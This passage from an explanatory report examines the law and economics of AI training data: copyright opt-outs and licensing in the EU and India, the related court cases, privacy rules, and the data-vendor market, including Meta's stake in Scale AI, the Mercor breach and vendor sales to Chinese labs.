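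A rough calculation only partly supports Sag. If labs paid $1 billion a year into a fund that was split equally among 3.15 billion web documents, the number in Ai2's mix, each document would earn about 32 cents a year. Someone with three blog posts would get nothing under ASCAP's rule. A local newspaper with 100,000 articles online would get about $32,000, which might pay for a part-time reporter. Equal division would therefore fail most individuals, as Sag says, but it would pay many small publishers that no lab has approached. The size of the fund is a political question. Paying by the page would also reward anyone who fills a site with machine-written text.

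Access is much easier to trace, because a product can log each page it retrieves. ProRata, which supplies publishers with AI search boxes, promises them half its advertising revenue, divided according to how much each contributed to an answer. Kelly said in September that, as far as he knew, it had not yet paid any of them.

Getting labs to buy licences is the harder problem. The RSL Collective offers one licence for all its members' content at a single price. When the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, described the collective in 2026, it had about 1,500 media members, including the *Guardian* and AP, but its licence was not yet active.

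Almost all of Denmark's press bargains together through a collective organisation, DPCMO, which has interim agreements with Google and other search engines for the excerpts they show in results. Neither DPCMO nor any individual Danish news organisation has signed an agreement with OpenAI, and in February 2026 DPCMO announced a lawsuit against the company. According to DPCMO's chief executive, OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish articles but refuses to pay. A united press can withhold future articles but can't take back old ones, and a lab can evidently tolerate giving weaker answers about Denmark. Brookings concludes that governments should set the rates by law and let publishers opt out if they prefer to make their own deals.

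### Small publishers and new labs

OpenAI appears to sign with one publisher per country, usually the largest, according to the Reuters Institute. Brookings finds that local papers, minority-language outlets and specialist sites are almost entirely absent from the market. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are worst placed, since big ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to discover them. This selection affects models as well as publishers' incomes. If a lab pays for a national paper and respects the local paper's block, its product will contain more information about the parliament than about the town council.

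Licence fees could also keep new labs out of the market. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing*, suggest that large labs may be paying for text they could use for free because smaller rivals can't afford to. Each deal also makes requiring a licence look more normal, which courts may take into account. Shishene Jing replies in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (ProMarket, 2026) that content owners have little to gain from suing start-ups with no money, so a legal rule in favour of licences would hardly affect those start-ups.

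Thomson Reuters did sue a start-up, Ross, however, and the cost of the case closed Ross's search tool. Jing's point holds best for a lab too small to compete with anyone, but such a lab will struggle to raise money if investors expect it to be sued as soon as it succeeds. Lemley and Noti-Victor's argument is weak on motive, because large labs have ordinary reasons to pay. They want a reliable feed, fewer lawsuits and access to paywalled articles, which fair use would not give them.

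Crawler blocks probably protect established labs from new competitors more than licence fees do. A lab that copied news sites before 2023 still has those pages, but most of the same sites now block the crawler of a lab founded in 2026. The new lab can use Common Crawl's archive, though many publishers now block Common Crawl too. Google still gets new articles from nearly every publisher that wants readers. Except in the few countries with rules on the practice, it can use those articles in AI answers on terms it sets.

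## European opt-outs and India's proposal for compulsory payment

Most people who publish online never say whether AI labs may train on their work, so a lot depends on what the law assumes when an author says nothing. Under an opt-out rule, labs may use the text until the author objects. Under an opt-in rule, they need permission first. Under a compulsory licence, they may use it even if the author objects, but they must pay a rate that someone else sets.

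European Union copyright law has an opt-out rule. Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 it has let anyone copy works to analyse them unless the copying unreasonably harms the owner, and owners cannot opt out. Britain is stricter and allows such copying without permission only for non-commercial research. The British government proposed an EU-style opt-out in late 2024 but stopped backing it after musicians and writers protested. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence.

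### The EU's exception for text and data mining

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". The person copying must have lawful access to the work and may keep the copy only as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out by reserving their rights, which they must do in a machine-readable form for online works. They cannot opt out of Article 3, a separate exception for research organisations.

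Legislators passed the directive more than three years before ChatGPT came out, so it was unclear whether training a language model counts as mining. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU Court of Justice, thinks that as a rule it does. He gave this opinion in November 2026 in a case about Google's chatbot, discussed below. The judges often follow an Advocate General's independent advice but don't have to.

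The leading case on machine-readable objections is photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION, a German non-profit association that publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a description. To build the dataset in 2021, LAION downloaded the images and used software to check that the descriptions matched. One image was a preview of a Kneschke picture on the site of a stock photo agency whose terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Courts in Hamburg ruled against Kneschke twice.

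CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) translates the court's summary of the dispute. The Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION in December 2025 on two grounds. First, comparing an image with its description is text and data mining, so the court didn't need to decide whether training a model is too. The agency's ban had no effect because Kneschke had not shown that software in the second half of 2021 could read a ban written in ordinary language. Second, LAION was a research organisation, even though commercial AI companies can also use its dataset. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up Kneschke's further appeal and scheduled a hearing for September 3, 2026. It will rule on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

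The second ground could become a way around opt-outs if a non-profit can collect data that a company may not. LAION's dataset limits this problem because it contains links to images, not the images. A lab that wants to train on the images has to download them again, and a commercial lab then has to rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs. A research group that published full texts would be a harder case.

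Whether an objection is machine-readable also depends on what machines can do at the time. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid ways to object, and perhaps even a sentence in a site's terms of use, if current crawlers can reliably understand it. A ban that was not machine-readable in 2021 might therefore be so today. A lab could afford to check for such bans. At one cent per site, having a model read the terms of ten million websites would cost $100,000.

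The greater difficulty is that such sentences are often vague. The stock agency's ban on bots, read literally, would also keep out search engines, which a company selling photographs presumably wants to let in. A standard signal would avoid this guesswork, but there is no agreed one. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences, submitted *Key Issues* (2026) to a European Commission consultation. In it, the organisation complains that AI developers don't respect existing tools such as robots.txt, and calls for a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. A registry could help authors whose work appears on other people's websites, where their own robots.txt files have no effect.

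The technology industry worries that it will have to obey too many opt-out signals. Writing on an industry-backed site, Wham (2026) argues in *Copyright & AI* that the Commission should support international standards and not require opt-out tools that don't work well. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to honour a common robots.txt signal against training. The signal doesn't cover pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question.

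### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The Act is meant to apply these requirements to any such model on the EU market, even if the developer trained it elsewhere, because a lab could otherwise avoid the opt-out rule by training in a country without one.

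The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice explains the duties in more detail. Developers who sign it promise to follow robots.txt, not bypass paywalls, and exclude known piracy sites from their crawls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

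Szpunar points to the public summaries as a way for owners to check whether a lab respected their objection. AIAL found that the summaries so far don't name the websites that labs crawled, so owners can't yet do this. If the Commission enforced the requirement to name them, newspapers could check the list, but most bloggers still couldn't, because the template requires labs to list only the sites that supplied the most content.

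### Song lyrics inside a model

The exception may cover the copies a lab makes while preparing to train but not what ends up in the model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. A Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour in November 2025.

The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich Court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the evidence included the probabilities the model gave to each successive token, which were often close to 100%. A model that gives each of 100 tokens a 99% probability will produce the whole passage about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 50% per token, which would still be high for ordinary prose, the chance is less than one in 10^30. A model that reproduces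 a verse has therefore almost certainly stored it in some form.

OpenAI relied on the mining exception. The court replied that a memorised text no longer serves any analysis and is a copy that remains in the model. It distinguished LAION's case, which concerned copying images to build a dataset. The two decisions are compatible, so a lab can lawfully copy a song for training if the owner hasn't objected and still infringe copyright if the model memorises it. The ruling was a first-instance judgment and was not final when the court issued it.

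The ruling helps owners of short, famous texts most. Models memorise what they see many times, and popular lyrics appear on thousands of pages. An ordinary blog post that appears once is much less likely to be memorised, so its author would gain little. GEMA also bargains for songwriters. In 2024 it proposed a licence under which AI providers would pay 30% of their net income.

### Like Company v. Google

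The first case about generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice began with an article by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that runs a free news site about Lake Balaton. The article, published in July 2023, reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's Gemini for a summary of it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, its exact dimensions and the objections of critics, none of which were in the article.

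Like Company relied on an EU right that gives press publishers control over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in its articles. The Hungarian court asked the EU court whether training on the articles or using them to answer questions infringed this right.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing indicates that Google trained on these articles and because training isn't an "online use". Szpunar's view that the mining exception generally covers training is therefore only guidance, and he reserves the right to refine it in later cases.

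The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the Advocate General's test for chatbot answers, which gives publishers some protection. Anyone may repeat facts, but a chatbot's use of an article can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got around a paywall or another effective barrier, or if its answer follows the article's way of telling the story so closely that the user no longer needs to read the article. The provider is responsible if such uses are part of its business model or if it hasn't taken credible measures against them.

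Like Company itself would probably lose under this test. Its site has no paywall, and Gemini's answer was mostly made up, so it can hardly be a close copy of the article. But Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open have implicitly agreed to let chatbots use them. The court heard the case in March 2026, and the judges are still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

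Szpunar thinks his approach leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disagrees. He counts 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source, and notes that Szpunar cites none of the competition authorities that have studied it. Szpunar acknowledges that blocking Google's bots may affect how a site appears in search results, which is the problem the British rules are meant to solve. Schrepel's argument is stronger for Google, but Szpunar's claim is more plausible for a chatbot company without a search engine.

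Legal scholars have also warned against giving owners too much. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* raises the prospect of a "licensing economy" in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service while creators' consent and the fair division of revenue remain unresolved. News publishers' licences so far give some support to this worry, since most are between large companies.

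### Personal data and Meta's use of public posts

Copyright belongs to the person who wrote a text, while data protection law protects the people the text is about. If a man writes on Facebook that his sister has cancer, he owns the copyright in the post, but the diagnosis is her personal data. She cannot use the opt-out in the copyright directive, because she does not own the copyright.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that uses personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent, which is an opt-in, or legitimate interest, which works much more like an opt-out. A company that relies on legitimate interest must pass three tests: it must have a lawful and real interest, it must need the data because no less intrusive method would work as well, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. Those people can then object. In December 2024 the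 EU's data protection authorities accepted that AI developers could pass these tests in some cases.

Meta chose this basis for training its models on what Europeans post on Facebook and Instagram. It had shelved an earlier plan in June 2024 at the request of its Irish regulator. In April 2025 it announced that training would start on May 27, on public posts and comments by adults and on people's conversations with its AI assistant, but not on private messages between users. Meta notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form, and said it would honour every objection. That is more generous than the GDPR's usual rule, under which people have to give reasons arising from their own situation and a company can sometimes refuse.

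A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused on May 23, four days before the training was due to start. It accepted that training AI was a legitimate interest and saw no milder method that would achieve the same result. In weighing that interest against users' interests, it stressed that Meta would use only public posts, remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and let users keep their posts out by objecting or making them private. It also noted that Meta had announced the plan in 2024, so people who posted publicly after that could have expected such use.

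The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion and political opinions. The Cologne court reasoned that users who publish such facts about themselves have made them public. For facts about other people, it held that the ban on processing them takes effect once the person concerned asks for removal. The sister in the example would have to learn that her brother's post exists and then ask Meta to remove it. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, because it demands the most vigilance from people who may not even have a Facebook account. The court ruled in urgent proceedings after only a brief examination of the facts, and other courts don't have to follow its decision.

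The Austrian privacy group noyb disputes that Meta can rely on legitimate interest to train AI on people's posts without their consent. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice decided that Meta could not rely on it for personalised advertising, and noyb sees no reason why training AI should be easier to justify. It also argues that Meta could ask users for consent. If 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users agreed, the company would have the posts of 40 million people, which noyb considers plenty for learning European languages. An objection achieves little if it comes after a model has been trained on the post.

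Noyb's second argument bears on the necessity test. If posts from 40 million volunteers are enough, Meta doesn't need everyone else's. Meta's best answer is that volunteers differ from other people, so a model trained only on their posts would reflect less of how others write. Nobody has published an experiment comparing a model trained on volunteers' posts with one trained on everyone's. Meta could run one, but it has little reason to as long as courts accept its account of what it needs.

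In November 2025 the Commission proposed settling the legal question through the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. A new article in the GDPR would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, unless another law requires consent or the interests of the people whose data is used outweigh the developer's. Developers would have to limit the data they use and give everyone an unconditional right to object, as Meta did voluntarily. A further exception would cover sensitive data that remains in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. Noyb complains that this would privilege AI over other ways of using the same data. The proposal would not change the copyright exception, and the European Parliament and the member states must approve it.

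### India's proposal for a compulsory licence

The committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade rejected the European approach. In a working paper published in December 2025, it proposed that AI developers receive an automatic licence to train on every copyrighted work they can lawfully access. Authors could not refuse. Developers would still have to pay for subscriptions to paywalled works.

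Under India's proposal, developers would pay nothing until they earned money from a model. They would then owe a percentage of the worldwide revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted works, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. Companies that already sell such systems would also owe royalties for past training. A single non-profit body made up of copyright owners' organisations would collect and distribute the money, and authors would register their works to receive a share.

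The committee gave several reasons for denying authors a veto. Small creators often don't know how to opt out and can't check whether AI developers complied. Negotiating with millions of owners would cost too much, especially for start-ups. And if many owners withheld their work, models would learn from a narrower selection of text and might serve Indians badly. The first reason supports paying authors who don't opt out, but it is a poor reason for overriding those who do. The concern about narrower training data is stronger, since a model's usefulness in a language with little online text can depend on a few large archives.

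A share of revenue would burden small companies much less than a price per work. At a rate of 1%, a start-up with $1 million in revenue would owe $10,000 for the use of the same texts that would cost a lab with $20 billion in revenue $200 million. At $3,000 per book, the price in Anthropic's settlement, $10,000 would buy the rights to only about three books.

The revenue subject to India's proposed payment is harder to define than the rate. Google earns money from advertisements on search pages that include AI answers, and the collecting body would have to decide how much of that money comes from AI. A company that gives its model away to sell more chips might owe nothing. A share of worldwide revenue is also a lot for one country to claim. If 20 countries each charged 2%, a lab would owe 40% of its revenue.

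Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, sat on the committee and dissented. It compared the royalty to a tax on innovation and preferred an exception for text and data mining that would let owners of publicly available works opt out. This is roughly the European rule, which many European authors consider too weak.

The plan appears to have stalled. The committee said a second paper would follow within two months, but by October 2026 the paper was months overdue, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

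The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi for training on its articles, and in the summer of 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to issue an injunction against ChatGPT. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision to consider whether such training infringes copyright. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the court disagreed with the government's paper and thought that developing language models would become unviable if it required licences from many sources. That is a good objection to an opt-in rule, but a weaker one to the committee's plan, under which a developer would need only one licence. The order is interim, and a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), warns developers not to read it as permission.

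### One blog post under three rules

Suppose Clara, a retired mechanic, publishes a blog post on repairing an old sewing machine. The three rules would treat it as follows.

| Rule | If Clara does nothing | What she can do | What she earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Labs may train on the post | Object, which works for later copying only | Nothing |
| Opt-in | Labs may not train on the post | Agree, if a lab asks her | Nothing, unless a lab asks |
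| Compulsory licence | Labs may train on the post | Register for royalties | A few cents to a few dollars a year |

Under the opt-out rule, Clara could object and then offer labs a licence, but no lab would need her post enough to buy one. Under the opt-in rule, a lab would have to find her and wait for an answer. If that took $5 of staff time per document, seeking permission for the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's mix would cost almost $16 billion before any writer was paid. Labs would negotiate with large publishers instead and leave Clara alone, which would suit her only if she wants to keep her post out of their models.

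If labs earned $50 billion from the systems the compulsory licence covers and paid 1% of it, and the collecting body kept a tenth for its costs, $450 million would be left. Split equally among the same 3.15 billion documents, that is about 14 cents a year for Clara's post. If owners registered only one document in twenty and shared all the money, she would get $2.86, which would barely cover the time it takes to register.

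In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) argues that easier access for AI developers always means smaller direct benefits for owners. Clara's case is an exception. She earns the most under the rule that gives labs the easiest access, because no lab would ever negotiate with her individually. But she loses the right to refuse, and a writer who objects to AI on principle would not sell that right for $2.86.

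If Clara lives in the EU and her post names the customer who owned the sewing machine, he can object under the GDPR to a lab's use of his name, even if Clara is happy for the lab to have the post. None of the three copyright rules affects that right, but he would first have to find out that the lab has the post.

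## Meta's stake in Scale AI and the labs that left

Copyright rules hardly affect the data that labs commission, because its writers sign away their rights first. Experts who work through the data vendor Mercor, for example, must sign a confidentiality and intellectual property agreement before logging any hours. The vendor and the lab then control the data. But the leading labs share a handful of vendors, so each vendor knows a good deal about several competing labs' plans. In June 2025 one of those labs, Meta, bought almost half of Scale AI, the best-known vendor.

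### What an order reveals

Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at reviewing merger contracts. Its team writes a specification for the tasks, the kind of lawyer who should write them, the format of the rubrics and the number it wants. The vendor finds the lawyers. At Mercor, candidates take a 20-minute video interview with an AI system and pass identity and background checks. Some then get access to the lab's own tools.

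While the lawyers work, the vendor checks their output. Surge AI lets labs specify narrow worker profiles and watch the results in real time, according to Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*. The lab can see how workers do on questions with known answers and how often they agree with one another. After delivery, a lab can run an ablation, training one version of a model with the new data and one without it. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Chinese labs now run ablations on each vendor's data and permanently drop vendors whose data brings no improvement.

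The specification reveals a lot about a lab's plans before anyone has written a task. An order for 300 merger lawyers suggests that the lab is preparing a legal product. The rubrics show what the lab considers a good answer, and the difficulty it asks for shows roughly where its current model fails. In 2026 Tencent prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, according to *The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter article that draws on *Forbes* reporting. A competitor who saw that request would have a fair idea of Tencent's plans.

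### The deal and the departures

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, according to *Mercor*, Kim's profile of a Scale competitor. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, more than 30 times its 2024 revenue of roughly $870 million. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new superintelligence lab.

Scale had also worked for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Google was its largest customer, and by June 13 Reuters was reporting that Google planned to leave. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* attributes this to fear that strategic and technical information would leak. OpenAI left too, although it had begun winding down its work with Scale before the deal.

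In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and ended its work with about 500 contractors. Its revenue is less clear, because it has published no accounts that would settle the matter. An investment analyst's blog post, also titled *Mercor*, relays a report that Scale was on course to pass $2 billion a year by the end of 2025, which would mean it had more than replaced the customers it lost. But the post also mentions rumours that even Meta's own data buyers were moving work to Scale's competitors. When Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that Scale had lost its focus on quality, Scale replied that its quality measures were "at record highs", according to Briefly's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*.

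### What Meta could do with a shared supplier

Economists have long worried about companies that buy a supplier their competitors also use. The new owner could learn the competitors' plans, give them worse service or charge them more.

Meta would gain from Scale giving competing labs worse service only if those labs couldn't quickly switch vendors. Suppose Scale makes $20 million a year in profit from another lab's orders. If Scale delivers late and the lab leaves, Meta's 49% share of the lost profit is $9.8 million. Meta comes out ahead only if the delay also moves more than $9.8 million in profit from the other lab to Meta. That might happen if the lab needs a year to find another vendor, but not if it can send the same specification to Surge the next week. The same reasoning applies to higher prices.

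There is no public evidence that Scale did either to Google or OpenAI, and it had little time to try. It also would not have been in a strong position, because Surge was already larger, with revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024.

The fear of leaks is harder to dismiss, because a leak can happen without anyone planning it and a lab might never find out. Scale had seen its customers' orders for years, and Wang, who had run the company, took that knowledge with him to Meta. A confidentiality agreement can stop him from handing over documents, but he can hardly forget which subjects Google found difficult. Nobody has shown that Meta learned anything this way, but a lab that can switch vendors cheaply has good reason to leave on suspicion alone.

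Employees can also carry secrets between vendors. In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee had downloaded confidential documents about customer strategy before joining Mercor.

### How quickly other vendors took over

Scale's competitors grew so fast that no single vendor seems to be a bottleneck. The table gives annual revenue or annualised revenue, which is a recent rate scaled up to a full year.

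| Vendor | Earlier revenue | Later revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion (2024) | $1.4 billion (2025) |
| Mercor | $75 million (February 2025) | $450 million (October 2025) |
| Micro1 | $7 million (start of 2025) | Over $100 million (December 2025) |
| Handshake | $5–10 million (2025) | Nearly $1 billion (a year later) |

Most of these figures come from Kim, and Surge's 2025 revenue comes from Moreau (2026), *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*. Two people familiar with Handshake's finances gave its figures to the technology news site The Information. Handshake had run a job site for college graduates for more than a decade before it started selling training data. Within about a year, it was adding more annualised revenue than Scale made in all of 2024. Labs that needed programmers could also turn to Turing, which was already profitable, with about $300 million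 in annual revenue.

These figures include the money that vendors pass on to their workers, and most of the growth came from labs buying more data rather than from customers leaving Scale. In TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025), Mercor said in June 2025 that it had grown by 45% a month for the past year, a period almost entirely before the Meta deal. Surge grew by only 17% in 2025. If anything, the rise in demand strengthens the case that vendors are replaceable, because competitors absorbed it along with the work Scale lost, and there are no reports that a lab had to delay a model for lack of a vendor.

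Vendors are easy to replace because they own little that a lab can't get elsewhere. The lab writes the specification and keeps the finished files, and most of the workers are contractors who can sign up with another vendor. Mercor, for example, first supplied more than 1,000 engineers to Scale for work with leading labs, according to its investor Felicis. The engineers complained about missed pay and a badly run platform, and within a couple of months Mercor was selling to a leading lab directly.

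The Information concludes that these start-ups "seem to lack any sort of long-term defensible moat". Contracts range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a new vendor can reach $10 million in annualised revenue with a handful. Palazzolo adds in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that vendors are "not absolutely crucial" and that their customers sometimes cut spending.

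Revenue is a poor measure of quality. A lab that moves a project may spend weeks teaching new experts what it wants, and the first batches may be worse. Replacement could also become slower if vendors hire more of their experts. Handshake's AI business now employs about 800 full time, according to 虎嗅网, and full-time employees can't easily take the same project to a competitor. For now, a lab that is unhappy with its vendor can find other experts, though switching may take a few weeks.

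### The Mercor breach

A vendor with neutral ownership can still expose its customers. In March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program for connecting software to AI models. The infected versions were available for about 40 minutes, and Mercor was among the companies affected. On March 30 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of Mercor's data.

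Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the stolen material allegedly included source code, candidates' profiles and video interviews with experts. Some of the experts' personal data was as sensitive as Social Security numbers. Outsiders don't know how many finished rubrics and tasks were in the files, or how much they revealed about the labs' methods. Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that the leak had made training data from every major lab available to China. That may be true, but nobody has published evidence for it.

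The seller reportedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy of the files, so other labs could buy them too. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the files contained even a few days' work by all of them, the asking price was a fraction of what Mercor had paid for that work.

Meta, which had caused the exodus from Scale, reacted most visibly of Mercor's customers. It paused its contracts within days, reportedly because it feared that secrets about its product development had leaked. Contractors began class action lawsuits over their personal data. But Mercor's other large customers don't seem to have left. By July Mercor was discussing an investment at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October, and still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

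The labs' different reactions to the two events make sense. A breach is a one-off loss that a vendor can try to keep from recurring, whereas Meta's stake in Scale gives it a permanent interest in its competitors' orders. Leaving Mercor also would not have recovered the stolen files. A lab could reduce the damage from the next breach by splitting its orders among several vendors, but more of its vendors could then be hacked.

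### A few labs account for most sales

The vendors depend on the labs far more than the labs depend on any one vendor. About 91% of Mercor's $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of general-purpose models, according to documents seen by The Information. Sacra estimates that Surge earned its $1.2 billion in 2024 from about 12 labs, an average of $100 million each. A vendor that loses one such customer needs dozens of ordinary ones to replace the revenue.

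Labs use this position in different ways. OpenAI has a central data team that manages its vendors, which should help it negotiate lower prices. At Anthropic, individual teams and researchers often sign their own contracts and have tried many start-ups. That gives new vendors a chance, and each sees only a small part of Anthropic's work.

A lab can also hire experts itself. Kannegieter notes that OpenAI has led a project to recruit former investment bankers to train its models. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how many hours of expert work the lab buys. If a vendor adds $30 to the cost of each hour and a lab buys a million hours a year, the lab saves money if it can recruit and manage the experts itself for less than $30 million a year. A lab that buys 20,000 hours would have to do it for less than $600,000. Large labs can therefore threaten to leave their vendors altogether, while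 small ones need a vendor and probably pay more per hour.

Exclusive contracts would let a large lab keep data from these smaller competitors. Since exclusive environments cost four to five times as much, a vendor earns more from exclusivity if it would otherwise find only two or three buyers, and less if it could sell to eight of the 12 labs. Exclusivity should be most common for unusual data that few labs want. In the Chinese data trade, buyers reportedly pay to take a dataset off the market (虎嗅网, *AI 数据公司凶猛*, 2026).

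Even an exclusive contract covers only the files. Once a vendor's managers have worked out with one lab how to write a good accounting rubric, they can use what they learned in a standard dataset for everyone else. Vendors have a strong reason to do this because most of the revenue from custom work goes to the experts, while a finished dataset costs almost nothing to sell again.

### Sales to Chinese labs

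In August 2026 *Forbes* reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American vendors of training data. *Forbes* got the figure from two entrepreneurs in the industry, who got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

The *Forbes* figure is probably too high, though the sales are still large enough to matter. Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China, or roughly $25 million a year, and AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, earns at least $50 million. That would leave more than $400 million for Surge, Turing and the rest, equal to almost a third of Surge's total revenue in 2025. 虎嗅网 puts China's whole budget for core high-end training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or very roughly $150 million to $290 million. The two estimates may define the market differently, since the *Forbes* figure covers data services of all kinds.

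The newsletter ChinaTalk published its own investigation on November 11, naming nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible, in connection with work for Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) explains that the strength of the evidence varied. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba training environments for software engineering. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a major part in improving two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

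Mercor reports that further training on 1,928 tasks written by its specialists improved Qwen3.5, a large model from Alibaba. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the model solved 27% at the first attempt, up from 16%. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. That is a large improvement for the money, though Mercor designed the test, and its account doesn't mention any sale to Alibaba.

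Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers. In December 2026 the founders of Micro1 and Scale publicly attacked Mercor for selling to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and said that Chinese customers now bring in less than 1% of revenue, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Micro1 and Scale both compete with Mercor, but Scale had already given up a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds.

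### Whether to restrict the sales

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China but not of training data. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that this is inconsistent, because a model needs both, and that the government could stop the data sales under existing law. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants a narrower restriction, and told the *New York Post* that vendors with US government contracts should not also help companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). Surge has worked for the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor won a federal contract in July.

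Opponents of export restrictions doubt that the benefits would justify the damage. The data consultant Sean Cai told *Forbes* that restrictions would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest labs could build their own expert networks. This assumes that vendors need their Chinese customers to survive, which is clearly untrue of Mercor but might be true of AfterQuery. The Chinese outlet 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) objects on principle to extending American restrictions from chips to data and expertise. However, China may soon impose similar restrictions, since its regulators have reportedly discussed limiting exports of training data.

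Enforcement would also be difficult. Mercor's experts live in more than 45 countries, and a Chinese lab could hire many of them through a vendor outside the United States. Appen, an Australian company, already works for Chinese model developers. Citing the Mercor breach, Kannegieter argues that if hackers can steal expert data, controlling chips is more dependable than controlling data, and that the government should help vendors with their security.

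The effect of a ban depends on whether Chinese labs could replace American vendors as quickly as American labs replaced Scale. At present they would struggle to do so. 虎嗅网 describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the people at the end of the chain earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only about the first 5% of the data was carefully made. A passage quoted in *ai-industry* (2026), a news digest, describes the data industry serving Chinese labs as "relatively poor quality", so researchers often build environments themselves.

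But investors are already paying for an alternative. In September 2026 UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. A ban would bring it more customers. Handshake built a business of nearly $1 billion in only about a year. If a Chinese vendor could do even half as well, the ban would delay Chinese labs by a year or two.

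## Mercor and the people paid to write and grade training data

When a lab cancels an order, a data vendor can look for other customers, but the people working on the order may lose their income the same day. This work used to consist mostly of labelling pictures or sorting text for low pay. Labs now also pay lawyers, radiologists and screenwriters, at many times the old rates, to write down what good work in their professions looks like. The better pay has brought little security, and pressure on these workers also affects the data that models learn from.

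### Cheap labelling on Mechanical Turk and in Kenya

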